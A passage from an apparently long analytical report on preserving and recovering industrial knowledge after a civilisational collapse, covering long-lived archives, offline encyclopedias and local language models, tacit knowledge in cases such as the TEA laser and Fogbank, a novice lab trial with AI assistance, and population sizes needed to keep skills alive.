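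Dartnell also looks for ways to skip stages that earlier societies went through. For a long time, charcoal burners let the smoke from their kilns escape. Dartnell instead describes baking the wood in a sealed metal container and condensing the vapours in a water-cooled pipe. The resulting liquid separates into a watery part containing acetic acid, acetone and methanol, and a tar that yields turpentine, creosote and pitch.

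General principles and simple remedies take up little space in a book and can prevent many deaths. People who know that germs cause disease have a reason to boil water, wash their hands and dig latrines far from wells. Diarrhoea kills mainly by dehydration, and the usual home remedy is half a teaspoon of salt and six level teaspoons of sugar in a litre of clean water.

The scientific method helps when a recipe doesn't fit local conditions. A potter whose clay keeps cracking can fire ten small samples that differ only in how much sand they contain, write down the results and use the best mixture. In a review of *The Knowledge* for Times Higher Education, Stokes (2014) thought the book was at its best when showing how science and technology advance together and how much each process depends on others.

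She was less sure that an ordinary reader could put it into practice. She found the treatment of acid production, for example, too brief to be useful, and she wanted more about politics, economics and religion. Any single volume would be too brief in this way. Someone building a lead chamber has to know how thick the sheet should be, how to support it, and that the seams must be joined with melted lead because acid attacks ordinary solder. Instructions this detailed for every process in this report would fill many books.

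Dartnell's reading list supplies much of this detail, and *The Knowledge* works best as an introduction to it. He gave Long Now a selection of about 45 works, which would fill little more than a metre of shelf. They include a guide to building an emergency wood gas generator and manuals on surgery and anaesthesia in small hospitals. About a third come from the Appropriate Technology Library, a collection for communities with little industry, so they are written for readers who can't order parts. A town with all these works would be much better prepared than one with only Dartnell's book.

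### Archives meant to last

Several organisations have built archives, or materials for them, that are supposed to outlast ordinary libraries or hold a more useful selection.

| Archive | Location | Capacity | Claimed lifetime | Needed to read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual for Civilization | A bar in San Francisco | 3,500 books planned | None, ordinary paper | Nothing |
| GitHub's code vault, in the Arctic World Archive | Former coal mine, Svalbard | 21 terabytes on 186 reels of film | 1,000 years | Magnifying glass for the text, camera and computer for the rest |
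| Memory of Mankind | Salt mine, Hallstatt, Austria | Up to 5 million characters per tablet | Up to a million years | Magnifying glass |
| Project Silica | No permanent archive yet | 2 to 4.8 terabytes per piece of glass | Over 10,000 years | Microscope, camera, computer and decoding software |

The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, began building the Manual for Civilization in 2014. The books line the walls of the Interval, a bar and café in San Francisco (*A Place for Conversation*). *What books would you want to restart civilization from scratch?* reported 1,007 books on the shelves and about 1,400 approved. Only one of the four categories consists of how-to books, on subjects such as midwifery, navigation and forging tools. The others cover history and the future, science fiction, and great works of culture. San Francisco is in an earthquake zone and is a plausible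 target in a nuclear war, so the list of titles may be more valuable than the collection, since other people can use it to stock their own shelves.

The Norwegian company Piql started the Arctic World Archive in 2017. It stores data on photographic film, and the frozen ground of Svalbard keeps the reels cold without power. The film's claimed lifespan has grown over time. IBTimes UK's *The world just got a Doomsday Vault to preserve its heritage* reported the company's figure of 500 to 1,000 years. New Atlas' *GitHub buries 21 TB of open source data in an Arctic archive* put it at up to 1,000 years, based on Piql's own simulated ageing tests, and the Arctic World Archive's *Preserve your legacy…* now claims 2,000 years.

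In 2020, GitHub, a website where programmers share software, put a collection of its data on film. To save space, it compressed most of the data and stored it as QR codes, which take a camera and a computer to decode. Survivors could see anything stored as pictures, text or lines of code with a magnifying glass, as a Bloomberg report quoted in NextDraft's *Backup Plan* pointed out. Every reel begins with a plain-text guide to recovering the rest.

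GitHub's vault also holds copies of Wikipedia and of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. GitHub's *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed* describes a later addition, the "Tech Tree", which is a set of readable works on computers and the technologies behind them. The Tech Tree is the part most relevant to rebuilding. Much of the wider Arctic World Archive is cultural. The BBC's *Visit the Arctic vault holding back-ups of great works* mentions scans of the Taj Mahal, Vatican manuscripts and Munch's *The Scream*, and the archive's own *Deposited data in 2026* lists a dance film. Reaching the archive from mainland Norway means crossing about 800 kilometres of sea.

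Ceramic tablets are easier to read. Martin Kunze, an Austrian ceramicist, started Memory of Mankind in 2012 to store them in a salt mine. Each of its densest tablets, 20 centimetres square, can hold about five 500-page books in tiny print, so Metcalf's half a million volumes would take about 100,000 tablets. Fired ceramic doesn't rot, rust or fade, so the tablets could plausibly last a very long time, though they can break. The salt will slowly close around the store, so contributors receive a ceramic token that shows where the mine is. The store is better suited to records for the distant future than to manuals that people may need next year.

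Glass can hold far more. Microsoft's Project Silica uses extremely short laser pulses to make hundreds of layers of tiny marks inside a plate 2 millimetres thick. *Laser writing in glass for dense, fast and efficient archival data storage* (Allison, Anderson and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) reports that a plate 12 centimetres square holds 4.84 terabytes. Nature Asia's *Engineering* (2026) equates this to about 2 million printed books, which is four times Metcalf's collection. The team's ageing tests suggest that the data could last 10,000 years even at 290 °C, but the tests don't allow for mechanical stress or chemical corrosion.

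Experiments support this capacity. In the *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' comments and the team's replies, the researchers say they wrote data through the full depth of the glass and recovered all of it. By contrast, *High-speed laser writing method could pack 500 terabytes of data* (2021) describes a University of Southampton method whose developers had recorded only 6 gigabytes. Microsoft's team also has a cheaper version that stores 2.02 terabytes in borosilicate glass, the kind used in oven doors. Its reader needs one camera instead of three or four, according to Microsoft Research's *Project Silica's advances in glass storage technology*.

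Reading the glass relies on machine learning to turn microscope images into data, so people who had only regained early microchips could see the marks but would have no practical way to decode them. One reviewer argued that people could probably still read the glass much later, because reading is simpler than writing, and that seems right for a society with modern computers. There is also no technical library stored in glass. Demonstrations have stored a Superman film, music and a students' collection of sounds and images. Black (2026), in *Project Silica*, reports that the research ended in 2025 and that the laser is the only remaining barrier to a commercial product.

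### Encyclopedias and language models on a laptop

A household can store an offline copy of English Wikipedia, which has about 7 million articles. The copy takes roughly 50 gigabytes without pictures or a little over 100 with them, and either version fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. A phone can display it using a few watts, which a small solar panel can supply.

Wikipedia's main weakness for rebuilding is that its editors deliberately leave out how-to instructions. An article may explain what a blast furnace does and who improved it, but not how to line one. Scanned manuals from before about 1930 fill much of this gap, and their copyright has often expired. The Long Now Foundation's suggestions include the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, though it had found digital copies of only the 11th edition. That edition, from 1910–11, suits survivors trying to regain electrical industry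 because it describes factories of about the right period.

A language model is a program trained on a huge amount of text to answer questions in writing. Some companies let people download their models and run them without the internet. OpenAI released two such models in August 2025 and published the following test results for them, using their highest reasoning setting and no web access.

| | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
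|---|---|---|
| Download | About 13 gigabytes | About 65 gigabytes |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 71.5% right | 80.1% right |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 6.7% right, 91.4% wrong | 16.8% right, 78.2% wrong |

The smaller model runs on a good laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. GPQA Diamond consists of postgraduate multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which guessing would score 25%. SimpleQA asks for single facts, many of them obscure, and its creators chose questions that earlier models had got wrong, so a model would fail less often in everyday use. More worryingly, the smaller model declined to answer only about 2% of the questions. It can reason quite well about chemistry, but it has room for relatively few exact facts and seldom declines to answer when it lacks one. Newer downloadable models do better on science questions, but any file of this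 size must omit most of the details in a large library.

A laptop uses more power running an AI model than displaying text. If it draws 60 watts and the model writes ten words a second, a 500-word answer preceded by 1,500 words of reasoning takes a little over three minutes and uses about 3.3 watt-hours. A 100-watt solar panel that collects 400 watt-hours a day could power about 120 such answers, or 40 hours of reading an encyclopedia on the same laptop at 10 watts.

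Unlike a book, a model can fit its answer to the case. Suppose a group wants to make sulfuric acid and has pyrite and lead but no saltpetre, which the old manuals call for. The group might learn from a model that an electric arc in air can replace saltpetre as the source of nitrogen oxides, and use the model to work out the size of the chamber from the amount of lead available. A model can also explain an unfamiliar term, translate a German manual or suggest why a batch of glass keeps cracking. Finding the same answers in a library could take weeks, and a beginner might not know which books to open.

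Beginners are also the least able to notice a mistake. A wrong temperature could waste a month's charcoal, and a wrong instruction about acid or high-pressure gas could kill someone. Books contain errors too, as Rodriguez's confusion over quicklime shows, but readers can correct a printed error in the margin, whereas a model may give a different wrong answer each time. The safest arrangement is probably to keep the model and scanned manuals on the same computer, use the model to find and explain the relevant pages, and take every quantity from the manuals themselves. People should still try a small batch first.

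Models also depend on hardware that survivors couldn't replace. The smaller model file is over a million times as large as the memory of the games console that runs Collapse OS. Laptops and flash drives would fail within decades, so a model would be most useful in the first years, when people have the most to learn and the machines still work. Survivors should print or copy out the answers that prove correct.

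### Archives compared with surviving governments

Jeffrey Ladish, who spent a few months in 2019 studying how civilisation might collapse, came to think that internet archives and seed banks were reasonable precautions, but much less likely to affect the long-term outcome than work at the level of states. Individuals, even rich ones, lack the infrastructure and staff to rebuild on the necessary scale. He pointed to West Germany and Japan after 1945 as evidence of how much a state's ability to plan and coordinate matters.

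Where a government survives, its institutions seem to matter more to rebuilding than stored knowledge does. A ministry can send engineers to a damaged power station, feed them while they work and order a thousand copies of the manual, none of which an archive can do. The recoveries of Germany and Japan after the Second World War are weak evidence about a catastrophe that kills most of humanity, because Germany lost roughly a tenth of its people and Japan about a twentieth, and both kept factories, officials and outside help.

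Ladish's comparison also matters less if collapse has destroyed the large institutions, because scattered towns would then have to manage with whatever books they could reach. Books are cheap enough that nobody needs to choose between the two. A government could put Dartnell's shelf of manuals in every district library for far less than the price of a power station.

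## Skills that written instructions do not carry

A foundry manual may include the instruction to pour iron once it runs freely, but someone who has never seen molten iron can't tell when that is. An experienced founder judges it by the metal's colour and how it moves in the ladle, and might struggle to describe either. The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the term tacit knowledge for skill of this kind, which people have but can't fully put into words. They usually learn it by working beside someone who has it. If much of industry depends on tacit knowledge, survivors might be unable to practise a trade even if they had every book about it.

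### Copying a laser

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The laser runs on carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure, where an electric current tends to jump through the gas as a single spark instead of spreading evenly. The Canadian laboratory prevented this by sending very short pulses of current across the laser instead of along it. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could make another in a few days.

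Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and later at five in North America. Several had tried to build one using only written sources, including unpublished reports, but none had succeeded. The laboratories that learned from others had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a group that had a working laser. Many failed after a first visit and had to go back. Every group that passed on the skill had built a laser itself. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who knew all the details but had never built one, and both failed.

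One British laboratory had particular trouble making the electrodes. It had equations for their shape and thought the metal had to match them very closely, which it couldn't manage. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thought the first laboratory could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to the others.

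Much of the missing knowledge could have been written down, some of it in a sentence as short as "Banister rail will do". Some scientists also withheld information from competitors, and one at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". A later article included scale drawings and part numbers, but an American group that planned to follow it still telephoned to check the tolerances.

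Better manuals would not have solved the whole problem, because the laser builders didn't know which details mattered. One laser worked because of an electrical property of its transformer that people then considered insignificant. Builders are less likely to overlook such details in a lathe or a steam engine, which engineers have understood for generations. Collins admits that a field as new as lasers probably suited his argument unusually well.

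Even so, repeating another group's work can take a long time. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes Russian measurements of how slowly a vibrating piece of sapphire loses energy. Western laboratories did not manage to repeat them until 1999, some 20 years later, and Collins blames missing tacit knowledge for at least part of the delay.

### Uninvention and Fogbank

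The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that nuclear weapons could in part be "uninvented". If design work stopped and the designers died without training successors, anyone who wanted the weapons again would have to reinvent much of what those designers knew. In a newspaper article that year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they pointed out that Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American design from a spy but still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original project had taken. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though some of its scientists had worked on the American project.

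These comparisons don't isolate the effect of skill, since the Soviet Union also had to produce the nuclear material in a country devastated by war. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that textbook physics would survive anything short of a social catastrophe, and that people who took shortcuts might make a crude weapon fairly quickly. They therefore argue that lost practice would slow people down rather than stop them. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) likewise treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament permanent, alongside changes to materials and institutions.

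The United States has had to relearn one such skill. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) decided to resume making Fogbank, a classified material used in some of its warheads, about a decade after production ended. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, the agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The first refurbished warhead was due in September 2007 and came a year late. The problem cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute and $24 million to keep an assembly plant on standby.

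According to a journal of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, cited in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, engineers reconstructed the process for making Fogbank from historical records. The new plant made purer Fogbank than the old one had, but the material needed one of the old impurities to work, so the engineers had to change the process to restore that impurity.

If the original makers of a material never knew that an impurity in it mattered, no manual would have mentioned it and no retired chemist could have warned anyone. The old plant would have kept the impurity in just by repeating the same process. Survivors reviving a process should therefore copy the old version first, including steps that look pointless, and improve it only once it works.

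The NNSA said it had never lost the recipe, though it conceded that retirements had complicated the work (statement reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK*, 2009). The Center blames bad management instead of missing expertise. This is at least partly right, because the new plant opened about a year late and the agency had interrupted its pilot plant trials to pay for other programmes. The $69 million therefore probably overstates what the lost skill alone cost. It also paid for a recovery by a rich state with working laboratories, which survivors wouldn't have.

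### Roman concrete and the Torres canoes

Over longer periods it is harder to tell whether people lost a skill, stopped needing it or ran out of materials. Roman builders made concrete from rubble, lime and volcanic ash. The ash reacts with the lime, so the mixture hardens even under water. The architect Vitruvius wrote down the proportions in the first century BC, and scribes kept copying his book through the Middle Ages, so medieval builders had both the recipe and the Roman buildings.

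Demand for Roman concrete fell sharply after the western empire collapsed. Few rulers could pay for great harbours and vaults, or for shipping ash from Italy to places that had none, and the skill probably faded because so few people had a use for it. In the 1750s, the engineer John Smeaton needed a mortar for a lighthouse on the wave-swept Eddystone rocks. He tested limes from different quarries and found that lime made from limestone containing clay set well under water. Rodriguez dates the return of concrete to 1824, the year of the patent for Portland cement, which was a later product of the same line of work. Smeaton's success suggests that people could have recovered the basic chemistry centuries earlier if they had wanted it enough, though it doesn't show that he could have built the Pantheon's dome.

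Vitruvius also seems to have left out part of how Romans made concrete. He describes lime already mixed with water, but in 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere found evidence that Roman builders often added dry quicklime. This left small lumps of lime that can later dissolve and seal cracks. A builder who followed his instructions would have got usable concrete, though perhaps not the most durable kind.

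The loss of canoe-building in the Torres Islands, in what is now northern Vanuatu, is closer to a pure loss of skill. The anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported in 1912 that the islanders had once built canoes but now crossed the sea on bamboo rafts, which served them badly. They still needed canoes and remembered having them, and there is no obvious sign that they had run out of wood. Rivers thought that a few specialists had known how to build canoes and that the skill had died with them. Canoe-building in that region also involved ritual, so other people may not have felt entitled to take it up, even if they had some idea how to do it.

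The evidence for this explanation is thin, since nobody recorded the last canoe-makers' deaths at the time. Disease and labour recruiting had also disrupted the islands in the 19th century, and a craft that few people practise is especially easy to lose in a small population. Still, the case is a reason not to assume that people will always recover a useful skill just because they remember its product.

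### Skills that people recovered without a teacher

Skilled people can sometimes copy a machine with no help from its makers. In 1945 Stalin ordered Soviet engineers to reproduce the American B-29 bomber from three that had landed in the Soviet Far East. They took one apart, flew another and kept the third complete for reference. Soviet mills rolled aluminium in millimetres and American ones in fractions of an inch, so the engineers had to recalculate the thickness of many parts. Their copy still flew in May 1947, about two years after the order. However, the Soviet Union already had an aircraft industry, so the engineers had most of the skills they needed before they started.

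Reviving an abandoned craft usually takes more experimentation. Smiths in the Middle East once forged patterned "Damascus" blades from Indian steel, but the technique died out by the 19th century. In the late 20th century the metallurgist John Verhoeven and the blacksmith Alfred Pendray learned to reproduce the pattern and traced it to tiny amounts of vanadium and similar elements in the steel. They suggested that the craft failed when suitable ore ran out. If so, the smiths lost a material they didn't know they depended on, much as the makers of Fogbank nearly did.

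Hobbyists have had success with books. Gingery's readers built working lathes from his instructions, and Zeloof made transistors in a garage without an apprenticeship at a chip company. In 2008, British enthusiasts completed *Tornado*, a new main-line steam locomotive, from 1940s drawings. The drawings were enough for most of the locomotive, but the builders ordered the boiler, which could explode, from a works in Meiningen, Germany, that still serviced steam engines.

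All these people also knew that their goal was possible. The builders of the first TEA laser had carried on despite assurances that the principle couldn't work, but after the announcement everyone else knew that it did. Collins found that scientists used written sources mainly to learn what others had achieved, and most of the British scientists first heard of the laser from a short note in *New Scientist*. Survivors would likewise know that every technology in this report is possible, and that knowledge takes almost no space to store. It would keep them from giving up too early, though it wouldn't help them find what they were doing wrong.

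### A trial with 153 novices

Direct tests of how well people learn practical skills without a teacher are rare. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped biology laboratory. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. The only teaching they received was safety training and a short course on using AI.

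The trial's main measure was the share of people who completed three core laboratory tasks. In the AI group 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% in the other group, a difference well within chance. The trial could have missed a real benefit, because so few people succeeded that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI users also got further through the intermediate steps.

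The results varied by task. The researchers had expected beginners to find it difficult to keep human cells alive and growing, because this requires sterile technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells, which beginners usually learn from a mentor. Yet 55% of people succeeded with the internet alone and 69% with AI, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. In a DNA assembly task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. These were factual errors, which beginners were poorly equipped to notice.

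Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including the AI models. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may convey some laboratory skills better than text does. Anyone preparing for a collapse could store films of people casting, welding and blowing glass. At half a gigabyte an hour, 500 hours of film would take up 250 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk.

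The trial can't show how much a teacher would have added, because neither group had one. *WeldAR* (2026), in which 24 novices learned to weld, has the same gap because it compares headset guidance with video lessons that stand in for an instructor. Hong and colleagues' participants also had only 156 hours in the laboratory, about 2% of a four-year apprenticeship. Survivors could practise for much longer, but they would have to make their own equipment and supplies. Today's best models are far more capable than those in the trial, but a model that runs on a survivor's laptop would be much smaller.

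### When nobody practises the older method

Survivors who lost an advanced method would want to fall back on an earlier one. In *The Technological Wavefront*, Nell Watson argues that a society short of resources would drop to a simpler level of technology and could lose a great deal of knowledge, because much of it exists only in the heads of some members of a single generation. Watson recommends keeping manuals from earlier decades as well as today's, so that people can work at several levels. The concern is that there may be nobody left who practises the simpler methods. A factory whose computer-controlled lathes have failed can switch to manual ones only if someone there can use them.

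A reader replying to Gertler's *W-Risk and the Technological Wavefront (Nell Watson)* (2018), a summary on the EA Forum, thought permanent loss of technology unlikely because it is so useful and most cultures develop it. Many old methods are also still in use. *Technically Lost* cites ox carts in Burma, basket-making in Africa and hand spinning in Bolivia, and notes that groups such as the Amish keep other old methods in use by choice.

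These are mostly the skills of farming societies, so they would help survivors eat and dress but not make sulfuric acid. Some skills of basic industry are also fairly safe. Many small foundries in India still melt iron in cupolas, and repair shops worldwide use manual lathes. Watson's worry is more serious for the chemistry and electronics of about 1900 to 1970. Almost nobody now runs a lead chamber, and few people make vacuum tubes. Even if every living engineer survived, people would have to learn these methods from old books.

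### Which skills need a living teacher

A teacher is most valuable for work in which mistakes are discovered late, waste a lot of material or injure people. The ratings below are judgements, not measurements.

| Skill | When a mistake shows | What it costs | Learning without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing, scraping, simple lathe work | At once | Minutes and some scrap | Practical |
| Forging and hardening tools | Within hours | A broken tool | Practical but slow |
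| Blowing glass | Within seconds | A little glass and fuel | Months of practice |
| Running a blast furnace | Hours or days later | A furnace blocked with solid iron | Very expensive |
| Making chips | Days or weeks later | A whole batch | Very slow |
| Making boilers and high-pressure vessels | Perhaps years later | Lives | Dangerous |
| Surgery | Hours to weeks later | Lives | Dangerous |

Long processes are especially hard to learn alone. Suppose a process has ten steps and a beginner gets each one right 80% of the time. The process works 11% of the time (0.8^10), so the beginner needs about nine full runs, on average, for one success. An expert who gets each step right 98% of the time succeeds in 82% of runs. If the beginner can test the result of each step and repeat only the failures, success takes an average of 12.5 steps instead of about 93. Gauges, thermometers and simple chemical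 tests can therefore replace some of a teacher's judgement.

Failed runs use up fuel and labour. If beginners ran a small charcoal furnace that should make a tonne of iron a day, and got nothing usable for a week, they would burn 14 tonnes of charcoal at the old Swedish rate. That is a year's growth from about 25 hectares of woodland. Making that charcoal would take one worker more than three months, even at the modern Brazilian rate. A village could spare the fuel and labour for a few such failures, but probably not for twenty.

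If a trade trained nobody new, its living teachers would disappear within a working lifetime. If its workers were spread evenly between the ages of 25 and 65 and stopped teaching at 65, half would be gone after 20 years and all after 40. If hardship also killed 2% of them each year, only a third would be left after 20 years. Fogbank's experts dispersed in about a decade without any catastrophe, because their plant had closed.

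If a pandemic killed 99% of people, most of the loss of skills would happen at the start. About ten people would survive from a trade with 1,000 practitioners. A trade with 100 would have one survivor on average, and a 37% chance of having none. Survivors from the same trade might never learn of each other.

A few teachers can rebuild a trade quickly if they start early. If ten machinists each train two apprentices for four years, and everyone then does the same, there are 30 machinists after four years and 90 after eight. Survivors should therefore look for furnace operators, boilermakers and surgeons in the first year or two, and have them spend much of their time teaching, even though they would produce less or treat fewer patients. Other people would have to grow food for the teachers and their apprentices.

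## How many people an industrial society needs

How many people a society needs depends on its goal. A few hundred people living close together might be enough to prevent extinction. Preserving a difficult craft may take hundreds or thousands who can learn from one another. Machinists and their apprentices need food, as well as iron, fuel and tools from other trades, so an industrial base needs tens of thousands to hundreds of millions of people, depending on the level of technology.

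### Avoiding extinction

The minimum viable population is the smallest group with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth. Rodriguez puts it at 100 to 1,000 people. A smaller group would have more inherited disease but wouldn't necessarily die out. She points out that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson assumes that 100 people would be enough if they lived close together, because groups of about 70 seem to have settled both Polynesia and the Americas. He thinks it might take many thousands if the survivors were scattered and couldn't reach each other.

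Designers of spacecraft for journeys lasting generations also disagree about how many people they need, and *World ships* (2020) explains why. Some look for the smallest crew that could stay genetically healthy, because every extra person adds weight. Others prefer crews in the thousands, because human groups have nearly always had neighbours, and an isolated group has nowhere to go when disaster strikes.

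Small bands of survivors would have the same weakness. Rodriguez guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors worldwide, far above the genetic minimum, because one bad harvest could wipe out a small band. A larger population would be safer because it could form many separate groups. If 8 million people lived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of losing all of them would be 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. This assumes that the groups' fates are independent, and a nuclear winter would make them less so. Even so, she thinks extinction is fairly unlikely if 800,000 people survive.

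Hanson argues for refuges, such as hidden rooms deep in a mine, stocked with supplies. He expects them to matter most if people differ greatly in their ability to survive, because a disaster could then leave a population just above or just below the minimum needed. In his model, based on deaths in past wars, the chance of ending up with fewer than *s* survivors is proportional to s^0.41. Halving the number of people needed therefore cuts the risk of extinction by about 25%. A sperm bank might reduce the number needed from 1,000 to 10. Hanson says this would cut the risk fiftyfold, but his formula gives about sevenfold (100^0.41).

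He would fill a refuge with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers instead of machines and books, because 100 people can't run an industry and perhaps can't even support a farming society. That makes sense for a last defence against extinction, but it is poor advice for a region with a million survivors, who could use the machines.

### Keeping a skill alive

People can also lose skills while their population is in no danger. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modelled a group in which every learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies turn out worse than the original, but a few turn out better by luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of those. The result is:

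change in average skill = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

- *a* is how far the most likely copy falls short of the person copied. It is large for skills that are hard to pick up by watching.
- *b* is how much the copies vary.
- *N* is the number of people learning from the same pool.
- *ln* is the natural logarithm, and 0.577 is a constant that comes from the bell-like curve Henrich chose for the copies.

A larger group is more likely to include someone who does better than the last expert. Average skill holds steady when the two parts of the formula cancel out, which gives the threshold:

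N = exp(a/b − 0.577)

The threshold is about 600 people for a skill with an a/b of 7 and about 12,000 for one with an a/b of 10. A group of 1,000 would therefore slowly improve at the first skill while losing the second.

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 Tasmanians had only about 24 items in their toolkit. Australians across the strait had hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and spear-throwers. Excavations at one Tasmanian site found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago, and none from the last 3,500 years. Henrich put N at 800 to 1,000 after leaving out children, older people and the sex that didn't practise a given craft.

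He rejects the explanation that Tasmania's cold, wet climate made the missing tools useless. The people of Tierra del Fuego lived in a harsher climate and had bows, nets, sewn clothing and canoes with paddles. They outnumbered the Tasmanians by at least two to one and stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

Archaeologists have since criticized both the model and the example. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues object in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016) that people in small societies seem to learn mainly from their parents, not from the best expert. Henrich had anticipated this objection. If people copy the expert only some of the time, skill changes more slowly but the threshold stays the same. The link between skill and population size disappears, however, if people copy only their parents or whatever most people do.

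Vaesen and colleagues also argue that bone points are the only tools the Tasmanians are known to have given up. These were easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. The Tasmanians kept producing baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make. If that is right, Tasmania is a poor example of a small population losing its most difficult skills.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed:

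- Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that larger populations had more varied and complex tools in a sample of 40 farming and herding groups.
- Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that also considered other causes, such as the risk of food shortages. Only two supported the population effect, and neither allowed for the fact that larger societies have more specialists, who get more practice.
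- Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, had groups of different sizes make paper planes over several "generations". The planes improved most in the smaller groups.
- Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population matters much less in such models if complexity means how strongly a tool's parts depend on each other.

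A larger group is almost certainly more likely to contain an exceptional toolmaker, but the size of the effect is unknown. Nobody seems to have measured a and b for an industrial skill, so the model can't be used to estimate how many machinists a society needs.

Written records also weaken the comparison with Tasmania. Farrell (2010) suggested in *The Tasmania Effect* that imperfect learning raises the number of people an advanced society needs, and readers objected that modern knowledge is written down. One argued that if someone once built a machine without a manual, others should be able to build it with a manual. Another replied that the first builder had experts and suppliers nearby and was making only one new thing.

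In Henrich's model, a good manual lowers *a*, the average skill lost in copying. Lowering *a/b* from 10 to 7 reduces the population threshold by a factor of 20. But a manual may also make people's attempts more alike, which lowers *b* and cancels some of the gain. The larger benefit is probably that printed instructions don't get worse with each generation, so people who lose a skill can start again from them, though they would still have to recover whatever tacit knowledge the book leaves out. For a literate society, the main danger to a small trade is therefore that its few members die or move away before they train anyone.

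### Food for people who don't farm

The number of people who can work outside farming depends on the farm surplus, the food farmers grow beyond what they eat. Modern farms produce a large surplus by using fertiliser, fuel and pesticides, all of which would run short after a collapse.

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* estimates how far yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat would fall if industry stopped worldwide. In the first year, yields would be 15 to 37% lower, depending on the crop, because farmers would still have some fertiliser and the world's diesel stocks could run farm machinery for about a year. Once both ran out, yields would be 35 to 48% lower. Parts of Central Europe could lose 75%, while Africa would lose about 26% on average, because its farmers use less fertiliser and diesel now.

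Ahvo, Heino and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different statistical method in *Agricultural input shocks affect crop yields more in the high-yielding areas* (2023). They estimated that halving the supply of fertiliser, machinery and pesticides would cut world maize production by up to 26% and wheat by up to 21%. Most of the loss would come from the lack of fertiliser, and the most productive regions would suffer most. A 75% cut in supplies would reduce maize production by nearly 40%.

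Real losses could well be greater. The study of a total loss of industry leaves out seed supplies, although most maize comes from hybrid seed that farmers buy each year. It also assumes that survivors would have enough hand tools and draft animals, but few modern cattle have ever pulled a plough. An earlier estimate put the drop in yields at 60%. North Korea had a milder version of this problem in the 1990s, when it lost subsidised Soviet fuel and fertiliser. Harvests fell, floods made the shortages worse, and the famine killed at least several hundred thousand people.

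These losses would be most dangerous if everyone were still alive. If 99% of people had died, the survivors could farm only the best land, and the harvest would depend mainly on how much land each farmer could work. A person with a sickle cuts about a tenth of a hectare of wheat a day, and ripe grain starts to drop from the ears if it stands too long. A horse-drawn reaper of the 1850s cut four hectares or more a day, although several people had to follow it to tie the sheaves. A small, basic industry can make reapers, which could help free farm workers to expand that industry.

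The next table shows what this means for a society of about a million people, half of whom work.

| Farming | Farmers | Free for other work |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of workers farm | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| 35% farm, roughly as in Britain in 1800 | 175,000 | 325,000 |
| Each farmer feeds five other workers | 83,000 | 417,000 |

Britain reached the middle row without tractors or factory-made fertiliser, though it imported some food, mostly from Ireland.

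Most non-farmers would work outside industry, building houses, weaving cloth, cutting firewood, driving carts, teaching or looking after the sick. If a quarter of non-farmers worked in mines, furnaces and workshops, the society in the first row would have 25,000 industrial workers, enough for 1,250 trades with 20 people in each. The society in the last row would have about 104,000, enough for 5,200 trades. Better farming could quadruple the number of trades without any growth in population.

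### Counting the specialists

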